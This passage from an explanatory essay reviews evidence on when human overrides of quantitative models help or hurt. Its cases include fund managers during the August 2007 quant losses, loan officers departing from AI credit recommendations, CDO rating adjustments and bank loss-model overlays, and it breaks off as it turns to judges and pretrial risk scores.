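In that example, the manager received an alert whenever the loss on a position passed a preset threshold, but could still keep the position. The manager sold more of the losers than before, but not all of them, and the strict rule then outperformed the manager. In the second example, the proposal was to build new positions faster and sell old ones more gradually. Buying faster would have raised profits, but selling gradually would have greatly lowered them, because this manager was already good at noticing when an idea had stopped working. These are a firm's own illustrations of its method, so they provide little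 evidence of how often managers are right to resist advice. But they show why a firm should score each kind of advice separately.

Even with a complete record of a manager's overrides, it can take a long time to tell skill from luck. Suppose the overrides add an average of 1% a year, with an annual standard deviation of 4%. After $T$ years, the average will typically be about $\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{T}$ standard errors above zero, so it takes 64 years to reach the conventional threshold of two standard errors. If the overrides add 2% a year, it takes 16 years. A firm can learn faster by scoring each override, provided that the overrides are separate bets. Twenty refusals to buy bank shares in the same month, for example, are closer to one bet than to twenty.

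### What managers believed in 2008

Fabozzi and colleagues surveyed 31 asset managers, 15 in the United States and 16 in Europe. Two-thirds had model-driven processes that allowed only 5–10% discretion or oversight. The researchers also asked whether the most effective process combines quantitative tools with a "fundamental overlay", meaning adjustments by people who study individual companies. Of the participants, 68% disagreed, 26% agreed and 6% had no opinion. Most of the investment consultants and fund-rating firms interviewed also thought such an overlay adds no value.

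Opponents argued that an overlay brings back the emotion the model was meant to remove. They said that if people can see that a model is missing something, it is better to improve the model. This resembles Grove and Meehl's advice to add any regularly useful evidence to the formula. Even a manager whose firm used an overlay doubted that most analysts were good enough, and called the analyst a "costly business monitor compared to a $15,000 computer".

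Supporters replied that some information is hard to put into a model, including the footnotes to company accounts and the effects of exchange rates. One manager, whose firm did not override its models, still thought analysts could be useful before a big trade. For example, a model might recommend shares in a German bank when an analyst knows that German banks have invested heavily in subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit). A consultant argued that quantitative funds can't gain much from any one position because they spread their money over many small ones, and that it may take a person to decide when a bigger bet is worth the risk.

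The German bank looks like a case of Meehl's broken leg, except that the market price may already reflect the bad news. A broken leg changes the prediction about the professor however many people know about it, whereas a bank's bad mortgages are a reason to avoid its shares only if other investors haven't already pushed the price down far enough. To be useful in investing, private information has to be missing from the market price as well as from the model, which is a much stricter condition.

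The survey measured opinions, which nobody checked against returns. The participants were mostly people who ran or oversaw quantitative investing, so they had reasons to think well of models. The statement they judged was also strong, and someone could disagree that overlays are *most* effective but still think they help some firms. It is also unclear what the 5–10% discretion figure is a percentage of. A manager who reviews only the largest trades may change few of them but much of the fund's risk. Firms that were starting to mix the two approaches told Fabozzi and colleagues that they planned to use performance attribution, like the calculation above, to find out who or what added value.

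### The dispute over August 2007

Some participants thought an overlay is most useful in extreme conditions. Another disagreed and said an overlay would have been disastrous in July and August 2007 because the market moved too fast.

In the week of 6 August 2007, many quantitative funds suffered far larger losses than they had experienced before. These funds bought some shares and sold others short, betting that their prices would fall, so that market-wide movements would roughly cancel out. Many also used leverage, or borrowing, to magnify small gains. On the Tuesday and Wednesday they lost heavily even though the wider market was rising.

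Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of this type, which each day buys the previous day's worst performers and sells short the best. With $8 of positions for every $1 of capital, and ignoring trading costs, it gained 2.0% on Monday, lost 4.6%, 11.3% and 11.4% on the next three days, and then gained 23.7% on Friday. Adding up these daily returns gives the week's result for managers who made different decisions:

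| Decision | Return for the week |
|---|---|
| Keep all positions | −1.7% |
| Halve positions before Thursday | −7.8% |
| Close all positions before Thursday | −14.0% |
| Close all positions at the end of Thursday | −25.4% |

Anyone who cut positions in midweek did worse than someone who left the model alone. Khandani and Lo call the risk-cutting "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous". Managers had reason to suspect that their models had stopped working, because the three-day loss before leverage was 7.6 standard deviations, judged by the previous year.

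They suggest that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, possibly to cover losses on mortgages and other credit. The sales moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. Those funds then cut their own positions, which moved prices further. They call these hypotheses tentative and based on indirect evidence. Lo was also chief scientific officer of AlphaSimplex, a quantitative investment firm, though he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger of crowded strategies.

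If this account is right, a model-only record is harder to interpret. A single small fund that kept its positions would have had roughly the returns in the first row of the table, but if every fund had done so, much of Thursday's loss might not have happened. Each manager's decision to sell could look sensible in isolation and still help cause the losses they all feared. Lenders' limits forced some managers to sell.

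The best-known story from that week is about Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, which is among the most profitable in history. According to Fin24 (2016), Medallion lost almost $1 billion, about a fifth of its value, within days. Executives were about to override the models and reduce risk when the market rebounded, and the fund ended the year up 85.9%. The article's moral is "Don't mess with the models", but if the rebound had come slightly later, the executives might already have been selling. The rule would also have been poor advice for Long-Term Capital Management, a fund that used mathematical models and collapsed in 1998. Its losses led lenders to demand more collateral, which forced it to sell at bad prices and lose still more.

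The recovery in 2007 was also less complete than Friday's figure suggests. Kane and Enos (2008), in *The Black Swan in Quantitative Equity*, found that the gains on 10 and 13 August were smaller than the losses on the 8th and 9th. Khandani and Lo's *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2011) traced the selling back to July and found that funds kept unwinding such portfolios until the end of the year.

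Another approach is to limit in advance how much the model can lose. *WARNING: Physics Envy May Be Hazardous To Your Wealth!* (2010) discusses what to do when a model is operating outside the conditions in which it is valid. One response is to study how it fails, and another is to admit ignorance and limit the possible losses. In the simulation above, a fund with half the leverage would have been down about 13% by Thursday night instead of 25%, and its managers would have been under less pressure to sell at the worst moment. A firm can test a limit like this on past data and include it in the model-only record, which it can't do with a decision that someone makes on a Wednesday night after losing 14% in three days.

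### Investors who could follow a formula or choose for themselves

Joel Greenblatt, a fund manager, published a formula for finding good businesses at low prices, and his firm then offered clients two kinds of account that used it. In self-managed accounts, clients chose which of the top-ranked shares to buy and when to trade. In automatic accounts, the firm bought and sold shares from the same list on a fixed schedule. Greenblatt (2012) reports in *Why Retail Investors Find it Tough to Beat the Market* that over two years, after expenses, the self-managed accounts gained 59.4% and the automatic accounts gained 84.1%. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gained 62.7%.

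Greenblatt says that many self-managing clients avoided companies with well-known problems, which included some of the biggest winners. This looks like the double-counting described earlier. The formula rates a share as cheap partly because other investors have already lowered its price in response to bad news, so a client who rejects the share because of the same news is counting that news a second time.

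Clients also sold shares without replacing them after the strategy or the market had done badly, and bought more after good periods. Because the market rose by more than 60%, holding cash reduced their returns. A client who earned the automatic accounts' 84.1% on 70% of their money and nothing on the rest would have gained about 59%, almost exactly the self-managed result. Holding cash could therefore explain the entire gap. In a falling market, the same habit would have helped. Greenblatt's totals don't separate the effect of holding cash from the effect of choosing shares, as an attribution like the one above would.

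The clients also chose their own type of account. More than 90% picked the automatic one, and the few who managed their own may have differed in patience or appetite for risk. Greenblatt also had a commercial interest, since his firm sold the automatic service. The result is still useful because both groups started from the same list, but it is weaker evidence than a 25-point gap suggests. The best self-managed account belonged to a client who bought shares from the list and then did nothing for two years, but this is a single account that Greenblatt picked out after seeing the results.

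*Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, testing a stock screen run by a language-model agent with and without analysts' recommendations. It measures results by the Sharpe ratio, the return above a safe interest rate divided by the volatility. The best portfolio from the agent alone had a ratio of 0.61, and the best with analysts' recommendations had 0.37. The market had a ratio of 0.27, and a conventional quantitative method reached 1.01.

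But comparing only the best portfolio in each group gives a lot of weight to a lucky one. With one portfolio construction method, adding the analysts' recommendations improved on the agent alone every time, in one case from 0.11 to 0.26. With the other methods, it didn't help. The value of the same human recommendations can therefore depend on how the portfolio is built from them.

### Funds run by people and funds run by rules

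*Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) used a much larger sample, drawn from a database of more than 9,000 hedge funds from 1996 to 2014. It compared "systematic" funds, where a computer applies rules with little or no daily human intervention, with "discretionary" funds, where people make the daily decisions. It classed a fund as systematic if its description contained words such as "algorithm", "model" or "system", and separated macro funds, which bet on broad economic trends, from equity funds, which trade shares. The returns below are annual averages after fees, excluding the part explained by well-known risk factors.

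| | Return | Volatility | Return divided by volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro, systematic | 4.9% | 10.9% | 0.45 |
| Macro, discretionary | 1.6% | 5.1% | 0.31 |
| Equity, systematic | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0.34 |
| Equity, discretionary | 1.2% | 4.8% | 0.25 |

Systematic macro funds earned three times as much as discretionary ones, but with twice the volatility. Harvey and colleagues conclude that the two types perform much more similarly after adjusting for the difference in volatility, and that investors' distrust of systematic funds is unjustified. All four authors had worked for or advised Man Group, whose AHL division runs systematic funds. Results varied so much between funds of the same type that choosing a good fund mattered as much as choosing a type.

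Like the studies Meehl collected, this comparison is between people and models, and it does not show what happens when people overrule a model. A discretionary fund may have no model to overrule, and a fund with "model" in its description may let its managers change every trade. The two groups could therefore have similar averages even if overrides help, harm, or do some of each.

The results also depend on the period. Fabozzi and colleagues cite a consultancy's finding that quantitative managers of large American shares outperformed traditional ones with half the risk from 2002 to 2004, a few years before the losses of 2007. An analysis on the website of CAIA, an association for investment professionals, compared systematic and discretionary hedge funds that try to cancel out the effect of stock market movements. The two groups performed similarly from 2009 to 2020, but the systematic funds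 fell behind from 2018 and did especially badly in the COVID-19 crisis. One explanation in the analysis is that people adapted faster to an event that was missing from the models' data.

### When managers do something unexpected

Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026) seem to offer more favourable evidence for human judgement in *Mimicking Finance*. They studied 1,706 actively managed American share funds between 1990 and 2023. For each fund, they trained a neural network on 20 quarters of data to predict whether the manager would buy more of each share, sell some of it or leave the holding roughly unchanged. In tests on the next eight quarters, the network was right 71% of the time, compared with 52% for a rule that always guesses the manager's most common action.

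The least predictable managers outperformed the most predictable by a total of 0.79% over the following four quarters. Within each manager's portfolio, the positions harder to predict also did better. Across all managers, the fifth of shares whose trades were least predictable beat the most predictable fifth by an annualised 4.24% over the next quarter. Managers with more of their own money in the fund were harder to predict, and those who had been at the fund longer were easier to predict.

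The network forecasts what the manager will do, not what they should do, so this finding doesn't prove that managers add value when they depart from a model. If a manager always sells a share after it has risen by 20%, the network will learn to predict a sale, whether or not selling is wise. If the manager keeps the share one day, they have broken a habit, but they haven't rejected any advice. A manager could even override the firm's own forecasting model every time and still be perfectly predictable to this network.

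The study suggests that a manager's routine decisions are worth less than the unusual ones, which would fit the broken-leg argument. But Reuter (2025), in *Discussion of Mimicking Finance*, which responds to an earlier draft, gives reasons to doubt that unusual decisions reflect skill. A fund whose clients keep adding and withdrawing money may have to trade in predictable ways and earn less as a result, whatever its manager's ability. A fund that drifts from its stated style may look unpredictable and earn more than its peers because it is taking different risks. Reuter also points out that predicting a trade's direction is very different from predicting its size and timing, and that being able to predict what someone will do doesn't mean being able to replicate it.

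Reuter also asked ChatGPT to criticise the paper, and it questioned how much of the accuracy comes from predicting that managers will do nothing. The 52% baseline partly addresses this, but the network could still gain much of its advantage by learning which holdings a manager tends to leave alone. The February 2026 version reports that adjusting for known risks hardly changes the differences in returns, which weakens the explanation based on style but doesn't rule out an effect of clients' deposits and withdrawals.

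### Funds that agree with a forecasting model

In *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance* (2025, revised January 2026), Hu, Rohrer and Zhang used a neural network to forecast returns from hundreds of numerical indicators and the text of over 2 million company filings, 697 million news articles and 261,179 transcripts of earnings calls. They measured how closely the holdings of American share funds agreed with its forecasts over two decades. For example, if a share makes up 3% of a fund's benchmark index and the fund holds 4%, the extra percentage point counts as agreement if the network's forecast for the share is favourable and as disagreement if it isn't.

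The tenth of funds that agreed most with the model outperformed the tenth that agreed least by 2.4% to 3.0% a year after adjusting for risk. The advantage was less than half as large when the researchers used simpler linear models or less information. This is indirect evidence that a fund loses money by betting against a good forecast. It is compatible with the apparently conflicting finding that unpredictable managers do better. A manager who breaks an old habit because a forecasting model recommends it would count as unpredictable in one study and as agreeing with the model in the other.

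Hu and colleagues attribute the funds' performance partly to the managers' ability to combine machine learning with human expertise. Trading on every signal from such a network requires a lot of buying and selling, which is expensive, but the funds whose choices matched its signals most closely traded relatively little. They also did well in both calm and turbulent markets. If people were responsible for the low level of trading, they added value in portfolio construction while leaving the forecasts mostly alone.

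The evidence for that last step is thin, because an automatic rule about trading costs could produce the same restraint. Agreement with the network also doesn't prove that a fund used machine learning, since a traditional stock-picker can reach the same conclusions by reading company accounts. The researchers do find that fund companies with more AI specialists tend to score higher, so some of the agreement is probably deliberate. Testing whether the managers' changes helped would require the original recommendations from each fund's own model, but public holdings records show only the final portfolio.

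## What happens when lenders and rating agencies depart from their models?

Unlike public records of a fund's holdings, a lender's files often include what its model recommended. But they don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and for approved loans they show only what happened on the terms the borrower received. If an officer lends 200,000 yuan where the model advised 100,000, the files can't show how the smaller loan would have performed. Researchers therefore have to estimate what would have happened if the lender had always followed the model, or run an experiment.

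People may have more to add in lending than in share trading. A loan officer can add information about a borrower that the model lacks, but a trader's information must also be missing from the share price to be useful.

### What a loan officer may know

*Soft information* is private information that is hard to put into numbers. *Informational Frictions and the Credit Crunch* (Darmouni, 2020) describes it as abstract, hard to verify and invisible to other lenders. For example, an applicant's file may show a pending lawsuit but not that he is the one suing, or list his debts but not that his son has offered to help with the interest. Loan officers learn such facts by talking to applicants, visiting their premises or dealing with them for years.

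A lender could add some of this information to the model, as Grove and Meehl would advise. It could easily add a field for "plaintiff or defendant", but it would find it harder to add one for whether the applicant's account of a bad year was believable.

Soft information is also easy to misuse, because colleagues can't readily check it. An officer who wants to approve a loan for other reasons can cite the applicant's good character.

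### A lender that brought people back

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. Loan officers made its decisions until 2020, and an AI model made all of them from 2021 to mid-2023. Then the company hired new officers and gave them the final say. Regulators had capped interest rates, so the model could no longer offset a borrower's risk with a higher rate, and it was refusing so many applicants that it held back the company's growth. The company wanted the new officers to approve some of the loans the model would refuse.

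The model uses more than 20,000 variables, including credit registry data and records of personal spending. It recommends approval or refusal, and in either case suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer then meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the customer officer who took the application before deciding.

Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that officers approved in 2024. The model had recommended refusing 61% of them. The officers were also more generous on terms:

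| Average per loan | Model's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Annual interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Term (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |

On average, the officers' decisions earned less than the researchers' estimate for the model, by about 0.5% of the amount lent. The officers did better on 52% of loans, and the median difference was almost zero, but their largest shortfalls were much bigger than their largest gains and pulled the average down. After the researchers capped the most extreme values, the differences ran from −27% to +11%. A lender can't earn more than the interest on a good loan but can lose most of the principal on a bad one.

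### Estimating what the model would have earned

The paper works through one loan. The model recommended a credit line of up to 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000. Because the model's limit was half the officer's, Chen and colleagues assume that the borrower would have drawn half as much under the model, or 50,000, and repaid half as much principal on the same dates. They recalculate the interest at 15.8%, apply the same discounts the borrower actually received, and convert all payments to present values using the rate at which banks lend to each other. The actual loan earned 5,933 yuan and the hypothetical one 3,491. The officer's contribution is the difference divided by the amount the borrower drew:

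$$\frac{5{,}933 - 3{,}491}{100{,}000} \approx 2.4\%.$$

The officer's version earns more in total here because the loan is larger. The model's version earned more per yuan lent, about 7.0% compared with 5.9%. Across the whole sample, changes in the loan amount accounted for 89% of the differences in profit that the officers' changes could explain.

This method has a serious limitation for the 61% of loans that the model would have refused, because it assumes the model would have lent to the same borrowers on its suggested terms. The average of −0.5% therefore doesn't show whether it paid to approve applicants whom the model rejected. Chen and colleagues reason that the company would have lent the money to someone else, so in one check they replace the model's interest rate on these loans with the previous month's average. Their conclusions about what helps and harms officers' decisions don't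 change, but the check still doesn't measure the result of refusing the loan.

In discussion slides that share the paper's title, *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Liu objects most strongly to the assumption that a borrower who defaulted under the officer's terms would also have defaulted under the model's. Suppose the model recommends a loan of 100,000 yuan, an officer doubles it, the borrower can't keep up with the payments, and the lender loses half the money. The method assigns the model a loss of 50,000 yuan on its smaller loan. If the borrower could have repaid 100,000, the smaller loan would have made a profit, and the officer did much more damage than the 50,000-yuan difference between the two losses suggests. Liu proposes predicting the risk of late payment separately under the model's amount, rate and term.

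The method could also overstate what the model would have earned, because borrowers might have turned down the model's higher interest rates or struggled to pay them. Without a better estimate of these effects, the average result is too uncertain to show that the officers lost the company money.

### When officers did better and worse

The variation between loans is more informative. Officers had to justify their decisions in writing, so Chen and colleagues could see some of the soft information the officers used. The table shows how much higher or lower the officers' contribution was in each circumstance, in percentage points of the amount lent.

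| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Comment mentions support from the borrower's family | 7.7% | +0.86 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit | 8.3% | +0.60 |
| Comment is among the longest quarter | 26.9% | +0.52 |
| Comment covers the borrower's suppliers or customers | 2.4% | +0.51 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.39 |
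| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5.0% | −1.05 |
| Rate is no higher than the customer officer suggested | 17.3% | −0.93 |
| Officer is behind on approvals that day | 55.1% | −0.70 |
| Officer has little recent experience of the industry | 21.6% | −0.68 |
| Approval comes in the last working hour on a Friday | 2.9% | −0.63 |
| Approval comes in the half-hour before dinner | 8.0% | −0.37 |
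| Approval comes in the busiest hours | 25.6% | −0.24 |

Chen and colleagues group the negative factors into conflicts of interest and limits on attention. Officers earned bonuses partly for approving more loans, and the company put up a large screen showing everyone's progress in real time. An officer who accepts a customer officer's low suggested rate may be doing a colleague a favour. The researchers treat borrowers with several loans and unfamiliar industries as signs of complexity, and the busiest hours and the half-hour before dinner as signs of fatigue. The evidence on fatigue is the weakest, since neither measure was statistically significant once the researchers included all the factors together.

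These results fit the conditions for useful overrides described earlier, but some of them have a simpler explanation. Officers usually lent more than the model advised, and the method assumes that borrowers would have repaid either amount in the same way. It therefore tends to score overrides well when borrowers repay and badly when they default. People with debts elsewhere may default more often, however carefully an officer assesses them. The factors also explain at most about 2% of the variation between loans in the separate tests, so a manager couldn't use them to decide which individual overrides to block.

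Soft information helped more, and complexity did more harm, when officers approved loans the model had refused than when both agreed on approval.

On 1 July 2024 the company began to give equal weight to the number of loans officers approved and the default rate of their loans from the previous 12 months when it evaluated them. Until then it had considered loan quality less explicitly. In the second half of the year, long comments, family support and explanations of lawsuits were more strongly associated with higher profit. Coming from the same province and approving loans late on Fridays no longer had a statistically significant effect, but being behind colleagues was still harmful. Complexity became more harmful, and the effects of fatigue appeared only in this period. Chen and colleagues suggest that caring about quality made the work more tiring.

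The change affected everyone at once, so there was no comparison group, and business conditions may have shifted too. The researchers also left out 6,730 loans that had not yet matured, which probably removed more loans from the second half of the year than from the first. Still, the results suggest that better incentives can reduce favouritism without making difficult cases easier.

The sample contains only loans that officers approved. If an officer turned down an applicant the model would have accepted, the company may have avoided a default or lost a good customer, and the data can't show which. This selective labels problem also complicates research on judges. Liu says it probably makes soft information look more useful than it is, because officers may approve applicants the model refused only when they have heard something favourable. The harm from conflicts of interest may be larger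 than it looks, since the refusals missing from the sample probably came from stricter officers. Liu suggests counting these refusals. If officers rejected fewer than 5% of the applicants the model approved, the problem is small, but at 20–30% the conclusions would need much stronger caveats.

### An experiment with a slider

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) randomly gave some lenders more freedom, which avoided the need to invent a hypothetical loan. The lenders were companies that supply goods and let customers pay later, an arrangement called trade credit. They subscribed to Credit2B, a service that uses a neural network to score each customer and recommend a credit limit. Many suppliers made the Credit2B report part of their approval process, so their staff had limited room to depart from it.

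At the end of November 2018, Credit2B gave about half of 428 lenders a slider to raise or lower each recommended limit and told them to use it to incorporate their "expertise and private information". The other lenders saw the same recommendations without the slider, and neither group knew about the experiment.

The system didn't save the slider's positions, so the researchers inferred its use from how much each supplier lent. Before the experiment, actual lending differed from the recommended limit by about 51% on average. That gap then grew by about 18 percentage points more for lenders with the slider than for those without it. Lenders with the slider made many small cuts and fewer large increases, and moved credit towards customers with lower scores, without increasing their total lending.

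Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more for lenders with the slider than for the control group. Their customers' credit scores from Experian, another credit-rating company, improved 2–3 points more on a 100-point scale. So extra discretion reduced credit risk on average, even though the lenders had moved towards customers the model rated as riskier.

The improvement came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts. The slider made no clear difference for listed companies or for private ones with accounts. Costello and colleagues conclude that people add the most when borrowers are very opaque, and that models can now use much of the other information that once gave relationship lenders an advantage.

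The slider made credit results worse for customers who bought from many suppliers. Lenders may have taken extra risk with these customers to win business, since orders rose 68% more in the slider group. That effect is surprisingly large given that total lending didn't change, and the figures rely partly on customers' own projections. But if even part of it is real, some of these overrides could have been good business decisions despite predicting repayment poorly.

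The researchers hadn't registered their subgroups in advance, so the contrast between customers with and without social media could partly result from searching through many possible splits. A separate machine-learning analysis found similar groups, but it measured where lenders changed their lending most, not whether the changes helped. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

### Private information or extra attention?

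The slider may have worked for some reason other than lenders' knowledge from long relationships. Sutherland (2020), in *Technology is changing lending*, points out that lenders made their largest additional changes for newer customers, about whom they had less time to gather soft information. The changes also appeared larger for listed companies than for private ones. Both patterns are the opposite of what we would expect if lenders were using knowledge from long relationships.

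Costello and colleagues had already suggested a reason for the first pattern. Suppliers investigate new customers closely, while the model has few past payments to learn from, so a person's advantage over the model may be greatest when the customer is new. On the second pattern, their draft found a statistically significant change only for private companies, but the sample of listed companies was small and the difference between the two groups was not significant.

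One of Sutherland's alternatives is salience, or how noticeable information is. The lenders with the slider also received an email, a webinar invitation and a banner on their homepage, which may have prompted them to look harder at accounts they would otherwise have left alone. Baros, Croci and colleagues (2023), in *Information Salience and Credit Supply*, show that prominence alone can change lending. When a company failed to pay a trade bill, every bank could find out, but the information was more prominent to the bank handling the payment, and that bank cut its lending more.

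The two explanations lead to different advice. If lenders used private information, they need the power to change the model's recommendation. If they just paid more attention, a reminder to review certain accounts might work as well. An experiment could distinguish between the two by giving a third group the emails and banners without the slider. The lack of improvement for listed companies is some evidence that lenders used private information, because extra attention could have helped with those customers too. But attention may also help most where the model has the least data.

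### Car loans with and without people

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found a clear advantage for automation. A large American car lender randomly assigned about 2 million applications to human underwriters or an automated system, and about 140,000 of them became loans. The system's loans were 10.2% more profitable and had a 6.8% lower default rate. Jansen and colleagues' 2021 slides on the experiment give the underlying figures: profit was 2.7 percentage points above the human underwriters' 26.4%, the default rate was 1.6 points lower, and interest rates were 0.44 points higher.

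Underwriters did especially badly where they had an incentive to bend the rules. The lender restricted high-risk borrowers whose loans exceeded 125% of the car's value. An underwriter who wanted to win the business could offer a risky borrower an attractive rate on a loan just below that limit. The machine's profit advantage was 7.5 percentage points for loans just below the limit, compared with 2.3 points for other loans nearby.

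The machine also had a larger advantage on complex loans, which the researchers define as those whose default risk is hardest to predict. People and the machine performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans.

This result need not contradict the slider experiment, because the two studies made different comparisons. Jansen and colleagues compared a machine with people who decided in its place, while Costello and colleagues gave everyone the machine's recommendation and varied how freely they could depart from it. People who would do worse than a model on their own can still improve on it if they override the right recommendations, as in the earlier example with 1,000 cases. The lenders with the slider could leave thousands of recommendations alone and change the few they knew something about.

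When a sparse credit file makes a decision hard for a model, a person has an advantage only if they have another source of information. A supplier may hear about a small customer's plans through regular orders and phone calls. A car lender buys loans from thousands of dealerships, so its underwriters probably know few borrowers personally. Chen and colleagues found that, within the same company, soft information was associated with better decisions and complexity with worse ones.

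Conflicts of interest appear in all three studies. Officers and underwriters took on worse credit risks when they were trying to meet approval targets or competing for customers. Before removing its officers' power to override, a bank would need to know how their final decisions compare with carrying out every recommendation, including refusals. None of the three studies measures exactly this, but a lender could do so by making the model's decision final for a random sample of applications.

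### Ratings above the model's limit

Before the financial crisis of 2008, rating agencies regularly departed from their models in one direction when they rated *collateralised debt obligations* (CDOs). These are investments backed by a pool of loans, bonds or mortgage securities. A CDO divides the payments from its pool into layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top one loses money only if losses wipe out every tranche below it. The agencies gave the top tranches their best rating, AAA, which signalled to investors that a default was extremely unlikely.

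An agency's model simulated how much of the pool might default. For a seven-year CDO, one agency's AAA standard allowed a default probability of just 0.08%. If the model found only a 0.08% chance that the pool would lose more than 30%, then up to 70% of the CDO could be AAA. In general, with $s$ as the loss rate that the pool exceeds with only the permitted probability,

$$\text{adjustment} = \text{actual AAA share} - (1 - s).$$

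Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the AAA share the model allowed with the actual AAA share for 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from one of the three main agencies. The model allowed an average of 63.4%, but the actual average was 75.5%, an upward adjustment of 12.1 percentage points. This shrank the cushion below the AAA tranche by about a third, from 36.6% of the CDO to 24.5%. Adjustments were positive for 84% of the CDOs, a regularity that makes them resemble an overlay more than a series of separate overrides.

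The agency made the largest adjustments to CDOs with the smallest model-implied AAA shares. In the bottom fifth, the model-implied share was 42.6%, and the adjustment added 26.8 percentage points. In the top fifth, the average adjustment was roughly zero. As a result, very different pools ended up with AAA tranches of similar size.

CDOs with larger adjustments had more downgrades by July 2009, even after the researchers accounted for CDO type and year of issue. Their estimates imply that an extra 10 percentage points of adjustment raised the odds of a worse downgrade by about 21% to 38%, depending on which other factors they included.

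The model's inputs were also lenient. Until about April 2007, more than 90% of the AAA tranches met only the agency's published standard for AA, the next main grade down. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its published standards, the AAA tranches would have averaged BBB, several grades lower. They put the difference in value across the 916 CDOs at about $86 billion.

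### Why incentives fit the pattern

The agencies said that they considered things their models left out, such as the manager's experience, insurance and access to emergency cash. If that information explained the adjustments, CDOs with more of these protections should have received larger adjustments. Griffin and Tang found that these three features explained almost none of the variation once they accounted for the model's own result and the amount of collateral backing the debt. CDOs with extra collateral tended to receive smaller adjustments, when one would expect larger ones. The CDOs that were adjusted most also went on to suffer more downgrades, which should not have happened if the agency had known something reassuring about them.

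Commercial pressure explains the pattern better. A CDO usually couldn't go on sale unless its tranches received the minimum ratings in its prospectus. The banks that arranged the deals had free access to the agencies' software, so they often knew the likely result before asking for a rating. If they disagreed with an agency, they could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another one. An agency that wanted to keep a bank's business had the strongest reason to adjust upward when its model allowed only a small AAA tranche.

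This is an inference from the pattern, since Griffin and Tang did not measure what any analyst stood to gain. The president of Standard & Poor's, one of the agencies, told Congress in 2008 that there was no evidence of misconduct by its analysts and that virtually nobody had anticipated the collapse. An unforeseen housing crash could explain why so many CDOs failed, but it doesn't easily explain why those with larger adjustments did worse than others of the same type and year.

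Honest judgement could also produce larger adjustments for lower model results. If analysts thought the model exaggerated the differences between pools, they would have adjusted extreme results towards the average, much as the formula for combining forecasts recommends. But they would then normally have lowered the highest results as well as raised the lowest, and good adjustments of this kind shouldn't predict downgrades. The analysts might also have relied on a separate simulation of each CDO's cash flows, but for the 408 CDOs with the necessary data, Griffin and Tang found that more favourable cash-flow results went with smaller adjustments.

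The downgrades are imperfect evidence because they are also the agencies' opinions. If analysts returned to following their models more closely after the crisis began, they would have downgraded the most heavily adjusted CDOs first, even if those pools had not suffered unusually large losses. Data on actual losses would be a stronger test. Analysts may also have honestly overvalued some feature that the data don't record, but that is a poor explanation for adjustments that nearly always favoured the client and had little connection with the protections the agencies cited.

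### Overlays on banks' loss models

Banks also use models to estimate how much they will lose on loans, and often add overlays when conditions change. A model learns from past defaults, so it can be slow to reflect new conditions. If the largest employer in a town announces that it will close, the bank knows that more local borrowers will soon struggle, but their payment records still look normal. If the bank waits until the model has enough defaults to learn from, it may set aside too little money.

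An overlay like this can work as a broken-leg exception for a whole portfolio. That scope also makes it riskier than an override of one loan, because mistakes on separate loans can partly cancel out, whereas a mistaken overlay moves every estimate in the same direction. Managers may also have an interest in its size, since setting aside more for losses reduces this year's profit and releasing the money later raises a future year's.

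Banks can test an overlay once the losses are known, provided that they recorded the model's figure separately. Let $M$ be the model's forecast, $L$ the actual loss rate and $o$ an overlay added to the forecast. When losses exceed the model's forecast, the overlay makes the final figure more accurate only if

$$0 < o < 2(L - M).$$

If a bank's model predicts losses of 2.0% and actual losses are 2.2%, an upward overlay (a manual adjustment to the forecast) of less than 0.4 points improves accuracy. An overlay of 0.5 points is in the right direction, but it raises the forecast to 2.5%, which is further from the actual figure than the model's forecast was. One such result could be bad luck, so a bank needs to compare the accuracy of the model's forecasts and the adjusted forecasts over many periods or portfolios.

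In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American banking regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaces guidance from 2011 and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It lists overlays, adjustment and redevelopment as possible responses when a model no longer performs as expected, and leaves the choice to each bank's policy.

The regulators also recommend comparing models' outputs with what later happened. When a model's design relies heavily on expert judgement, they say, this comparison "helps to evaluate the quality of that judgment". They are referring to model design, but the same test makes sense for an overlay added afterwards. The regulators also call for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts with enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get changes made. Independence mattered in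 the CDO ratings because an analyst whose firm could lose the client was badly placed to challenge a generous adjustment.

The guidance is not binding. The regulators state that they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, although they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. It covers conventional statistical models and AI models other than generative and agentic AI, which a footnote excludes as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to choose suitable controls for those systems under their general risk management practices.

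## Do judges do better than the risk scores they overrule, and how can anyone tell?

A court would find it hard to let a model decide a random sample of cases, as a lender could, because the decisions determine whether people wait for trial at home or in jail. Researchers have instead had to use judges' actual decisions to estimate how a model alone would have done.

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go free until the trial. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the main choice is between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail, which the defendant must pay before leaving jail. Researchers count a release as a failure if the defendant misses a court date or is arrested again before the case ends.

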